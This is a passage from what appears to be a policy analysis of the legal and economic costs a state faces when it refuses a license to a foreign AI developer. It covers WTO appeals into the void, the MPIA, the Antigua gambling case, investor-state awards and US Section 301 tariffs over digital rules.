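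When a developer from C fails a safety evaluation under an open system, A can cite the result to defend excluding it. In a club, A would have to defend the exclusion without having examined the developer, even if the model was dangerous. If A also recognizes B's licenses, it would have to show that B's test was as demanding as the one the developer from C failed.

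## What a breach would cost a state

Even if C wins on every legal point, the WTO cannot force A to stop refusing the developer. WTO law does little to constrain AI licensing if A is the United States, but it is a stronger constraint on the many countries that have agreed on a substitute for the WTO's missing appeals court. Any state could lose more from an investment award or foreign tariffs than from a WTO ruling.

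### From a complaint to retaliation

A WTO case begins with consultations between the two governments. If these fail, C can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all WTO members sit, to set up a panel. A can block the first request but not the second. In November 2026, the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

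Once a panel has ruled, members adopt its report unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. A then gets a reasonable period to comply, usually no more than 15 months. If A does not comply and the two governments cannot agree on compensation, C can ask permission to retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits worth as much as the harm. Arbitrators settle any dispute about the amount. Governments still use this procedure. The EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026) records that Indonesia invoked it against the European Union that year and that the EU formally objected.

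WTO remedies normally apply only to the future. A would owe nothing for sales the developer lost during the case, and the developer would receive no money. If the refusal costs C $200 million a year in exports, C might win the right to restrict about that much trade from A. It could put a tariff on A's cars, but C's own car buyers would then pay more.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

A can stop this process by appealing. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020) explains that WTO governments cannot adopt a panel report during an appeal, and that three Appellate Body members normally hear each case. The United States has blocked new appointments for years, arguing that the Appellate Body invented obligations that governments never accepted. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, leaving too few to hear new appeals. Since then, a government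 that loses before a panel has been able to keep the ruling from taking legal effect by filing an appeal, a practice trade lawyers call appealing "into the void".

The United States did this in DS623, China's case against the clean energy bonus that Washington had defended on public morals grounds. Jingyuan Zhou reports that the panel recommended withdrawing the bonus by October 1, 2026. The United States appealed to the non-functioning Appellate Body on February 23, so the October date never became binding. A day later, according to Kanth (2026) in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, the United States blocked a proposal from 130 countries to fill the body's vacancies. In November it blocked the same proposal for the 102nd time.

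Other governments have copied the tactic. Naidu counts more than thirty such appeals, over half of them by developing countries, so A would not need to be a great power to try it.

An appeal into the void would still carry some risk for A. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the EU to retaliate when a losing government appeals this way and refuses arbitration. An unadopted ruling can also be useful in negotiations. China and Turkey have repeatedly postponed a decision on a July 2026 panel report about Turkish measures on Chinese electric vehicles, to give themselves more time to settle.

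### The interim appeal arrangement

Some members have closed this loophole among themselves. Under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), set up in 2020, they send appeals to arbitrators chosen at random from a standing pool of ten. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) reports that Cambodia joined in September, bringing the arrangement to 62 WTO members, which account for 60.4% of world trade.

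China, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Brazil belong to the MPIA, but the United States does not. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (March 2026) does not list India or South Korea either.

If the United Kingdom refused to license a Chinese developer, China could therefore obtain a ruling that the British government could not block. China could not be sure of such a ruling against the United States, nor the United States against China, because the arrangement covers only disputes between its participants. The view that WTO rulings hardly matter is thus most accurate for disputes between the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI developers.

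In July 2025 the arrangement's arbitrators largely sided with the EU against China over Chinese court orders that kept owners of telecommunications patents from suing in other countries. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years, so the arrangement may be the only route to a final ruling for some time. A government that loses there and does not comply faces retaliation, the usual WTO remedy.

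### What Antigua won

Retaliation is worth little to a small country. The United States lost the gambling case to Antigua in 2005, when the Appellate Body still worked and the ruling was final, but it kept its market closed. Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.443 billion a year, and in December 2007 arbitrators allowed $21 million a year.

Much of the gap came from a disagreement about how the United States would have complied. Antigua calculated its losses as if Americans could have used its betting sites for every kind of gambling. Most of the arbitrators assumed the United States would have opened only horse-race betting, where it had failed to show that it treated foreigners fairly. A could use the same argument against C. If A could have complied by licensing the developer to sell one approved model, C's loss would be only the sales of that model.

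Antigua also had trouble finding a way to retaliate. It had fewer than 100,000 people and depended heavily on American imports, so tariffs on those goods would have hurt Antiguans far more than Americans. The arbitrators let it suspend American intellectual property rights instead. WTO members gave final authorization in January 2013, and Antigua planned a website that would sell American films, music and software without paying their owners. It never carried out the plan, and years of talks produced no settlement.

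A could also withdraw its commitment on computer services. Article XXI of GATS allows this if A negotiates compensation with the members affected. The United States announced in 2007 that it would withdraw its gambling commitment under this article, and it offered the EU, Japan and Canada better access to other services in return. Withdrawal would end C's future market access and national treatment claims but not its most-favored-nation claim, so it would do little to protect a refusal based on C's absence from the AI agreement.

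### Why investment awards are harder to ignore

An investment award gives the developer what a WTO ruling does not, a sum of money that courts in other countries can collect.

| | WTO ruling | Investor-state award |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | C's government | The developer |
| Usual remedy | A must change its measure | A must pay the developer |
| Losses before the ruling | No payment | Compensation |
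| Review | An appeal can block the ruling unless both states have agreed to arbitration | Only on narrow grounds, such as a corrupt arbitrator or a serious breach of procedure |
| If A refuses to comply | C may restrict A's trade | The developer can pursue A's assets abroad |

A committee can annul an award from ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration center, but not just because the arbitrators misread the treaty. Courts in every ICSID member state must enforce the sum due as if it were a final domestic judgment. For most other awards, the New York Convention of 1958 limits the grounds on which courts can refuse enforcement. State immunity still protects assets such as embassies and military property, so the developer would have to find property that A uses commercially.

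Pursuing a state's assets abroad can work even against a large state. In 2020 a tribunal ordered India to pay the British oil company Cairn Energy about $1.2 billion over a retroactive tax. Cairn then obtained French court orders freezing some 20 Indian state properties in Paris. India repealed the tax in August 2021, within weeks of the freeze becoming public, and later refunded about $1 billion. Spain, however, has spent years resisting awards over its cuts to renewable energy subsidies, arguing among other things that EU law forbids it to pay.

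The sums in investor-state cases can be far larger than Antigua's. *Ending Investor-State Dispute Settlement Mechanisms* (Mehranvar 2026) reports more than 1,460 known cases by the end of 2025, with 18 public awards above $1 billion. One of those awards came in *Tethyan Copper v. Pakistan*, after a Pakistani province refused a company a mining lease. In 2019 the tribunal awarded the company about $6 billion, including $4 billion for lost profits, although the mine had never operated.

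An AI developer that A refused at the outset would struggle to repeat that result, because nobody can predict what a model will earn in five years as confidently as geologists could estimate how much copper lay in the ground and how long a mine would last.

### Tariffs over digital rules

Governments can also punish A without going to a tribunal. The main American tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Investigation into Brazil's Acts, Policies, and Practices*, Section 301 allows the US Trade Representative to investigate foreign practices and impose tariffs on grounds that include burdening American commerce. The practice does not have to break a trade agreement, so A could face a tariff even if its licensing complies with GATS.

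The US tariffs on Brazil came about this way. In June 2026, USTR (2026) found that Brazilian practices in digital trade, electronic payments and other areas were unreasonable. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the United States Trade Representative determined content removal orders* (2026) records that the digital complaints concerned Brazil's favorable treatment of Pix, a Brazilian payment system, and court orders that made American social media platforms remove content. The United States imposed tariffs of 25% in July. Xinhua's *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil* (2026) reports that coffee and beef were exempt. The exemptions suggest that Washington was wary of raising American grocery prices. If Brazil wins its WTO complaint about these tariffs, the United States can again block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

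Europe has received similar threats. In June President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). On July 23 the EU fined Google €890 million under its digital competition rules. The next day Trump announced a trade investigation and said the penalties on American companies would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The US Trade Representative said the fine created uncertainty for the EU–US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026).

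None of these disputes was about AI licensing, but an American developer that was refused a license could ask for the same help. A's best defense before a tribunal is that the developer failed a safety evaluation. That might make little difference to a government that sees a fine as robbery, because it may see a failed test the same way.

### Promises in the reciprocal trade agreements

The United States has also written digital rules into the "reciprocal" trade agreements it began signing in October 2025, in which countries made concessions in return for lower American tariffs. In one of the most detailed, Malaysia promised not to discriminate against American digital services, through taxes or otherwise, and not to make American companies hand over technology or source code as a condition of doing business. It also promised to consult the United States before signing certain digital trade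 agreements with other countries, which could cover an international AI agreement that contained rules on digital trade.

Under a further clause, the United States can notify Malaysia when it restricts imports of a good or service from a third country for economic or national security reasons. If the two share the concern, Malaysia must then adopt a measure with equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for doing so. The EU made a looser commitment in its August 2025 joint statement with the United States, which said it planned to align its technology security requirements with American ones.

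These promises could push a country to refuse a developer a license as well as to grant one. Suppose the United States barred a Chinese AI service and Malaysia did the same. China could challenge Malaysia at the WTO, and because both belong to the interim appeal arrangement, Malaysia could not block the ruling. Malaysia could not use its agreement with the United States as a defense, because China never accepted that agreement. If it lost, Malaysia would have to either keep the ban and face Chinese retaliation or lift it and face American tariffs.

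The tariff relief that the United States offered in the agreements has become less certain. Trump had imposed the tariffs under emergency powers, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that those powers did not allow tariffs. Signatories then had less to lose by breaking their promises, until the United States began replacing the tariffs under other laws, including Section 301.

### Evidence that such costs change regulation

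Canada is the clearest example of tariff pressure working. On June 27, 2025, Trump ended trade talks over Canada's tax on digital services. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada said it would repeal the tax so that talks could resume.

Trade pressure does not always change a state's policy. The United Kingdom kept its digital services tax when it made a trade deal with the United States in May 2025, and the EU fined Google despite repeated warnings. Mondaq's *USTR Launches Brazil 301 Investigation, Requests Comments* explains that in 2021 the United States ended an investigation of digital taxes in several countries because they had not adopted the taxes while it was under way. The threat may have deterred those governments, or they may not have planned to adopt the taxes that soon.

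The evidence on investment claims is also uneven. Mehranvar, who wants to abolish investor-state arbitration, argues that the fear of large awards leads governments to weaken regulation. Her best example is New Zealand, which delayed plain packaging for cigarettes and said publicly that it was waiting for the cases against Australia's law. But Australia faced WTO complaints as well as an investment claim by Philip Morris, so the delay is also some evidence that WTO law can make a government hesitate. Mehranvar also claims that France softened a law on fossil fuels after an oil company threatened to sue, but this is weaker evidence because a bill can change for many reasons. Denmark's climate minister said that ending oil and gas production faster could mean "incredibly expensive" compensation, which shows that the government had considered the cost but not how far the cost changed its policy.

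For AI rules, the nearest case is the European Commission's proposal in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. The US government had criticized European digital rules all year. But many European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards needed for compliance were late. American pressure may have contributed, but the Commission had enough reason to propose the delay without it.
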